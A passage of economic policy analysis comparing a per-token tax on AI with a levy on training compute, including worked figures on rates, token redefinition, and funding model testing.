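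Businesses that use AI would pay the token levy as a production cost, so the case against taxing inputs applies. A tax only on AI services sold to consumers would avoid most of the distortion, since it would fall on consumption, as VAT largely does.

A fixed charge per token would also become outdated quickly. Suppose the government charges $1 per million tokens when the price is $10, a rate of 10 percent. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, as the price of a given level of performance recently has, a million tokens would cost 77 cents before tax and the rate would be 130 percent. Amodei's charge on a percentage of revenue would not have this problem, but it would miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

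Developers could also reduce what they owe under a levy on tokens by changing the unit, because they decide how their software divides text into tokens. A developer that made each token 25 percent longer would need 20 percent fewer tokens for the same text and pay 20 percent less. Operations are harder to redefine, which makes training compute a better base for a levy.

A small compute levy could pay for the closer examinations that a threshold triggers. At the rental price given earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, so a 5 percent levy would raise $700,000 towards testing the model. The money should go through the general budget, because a regulator funded directly by the levy would lose income whenever it discouraged a large training run.
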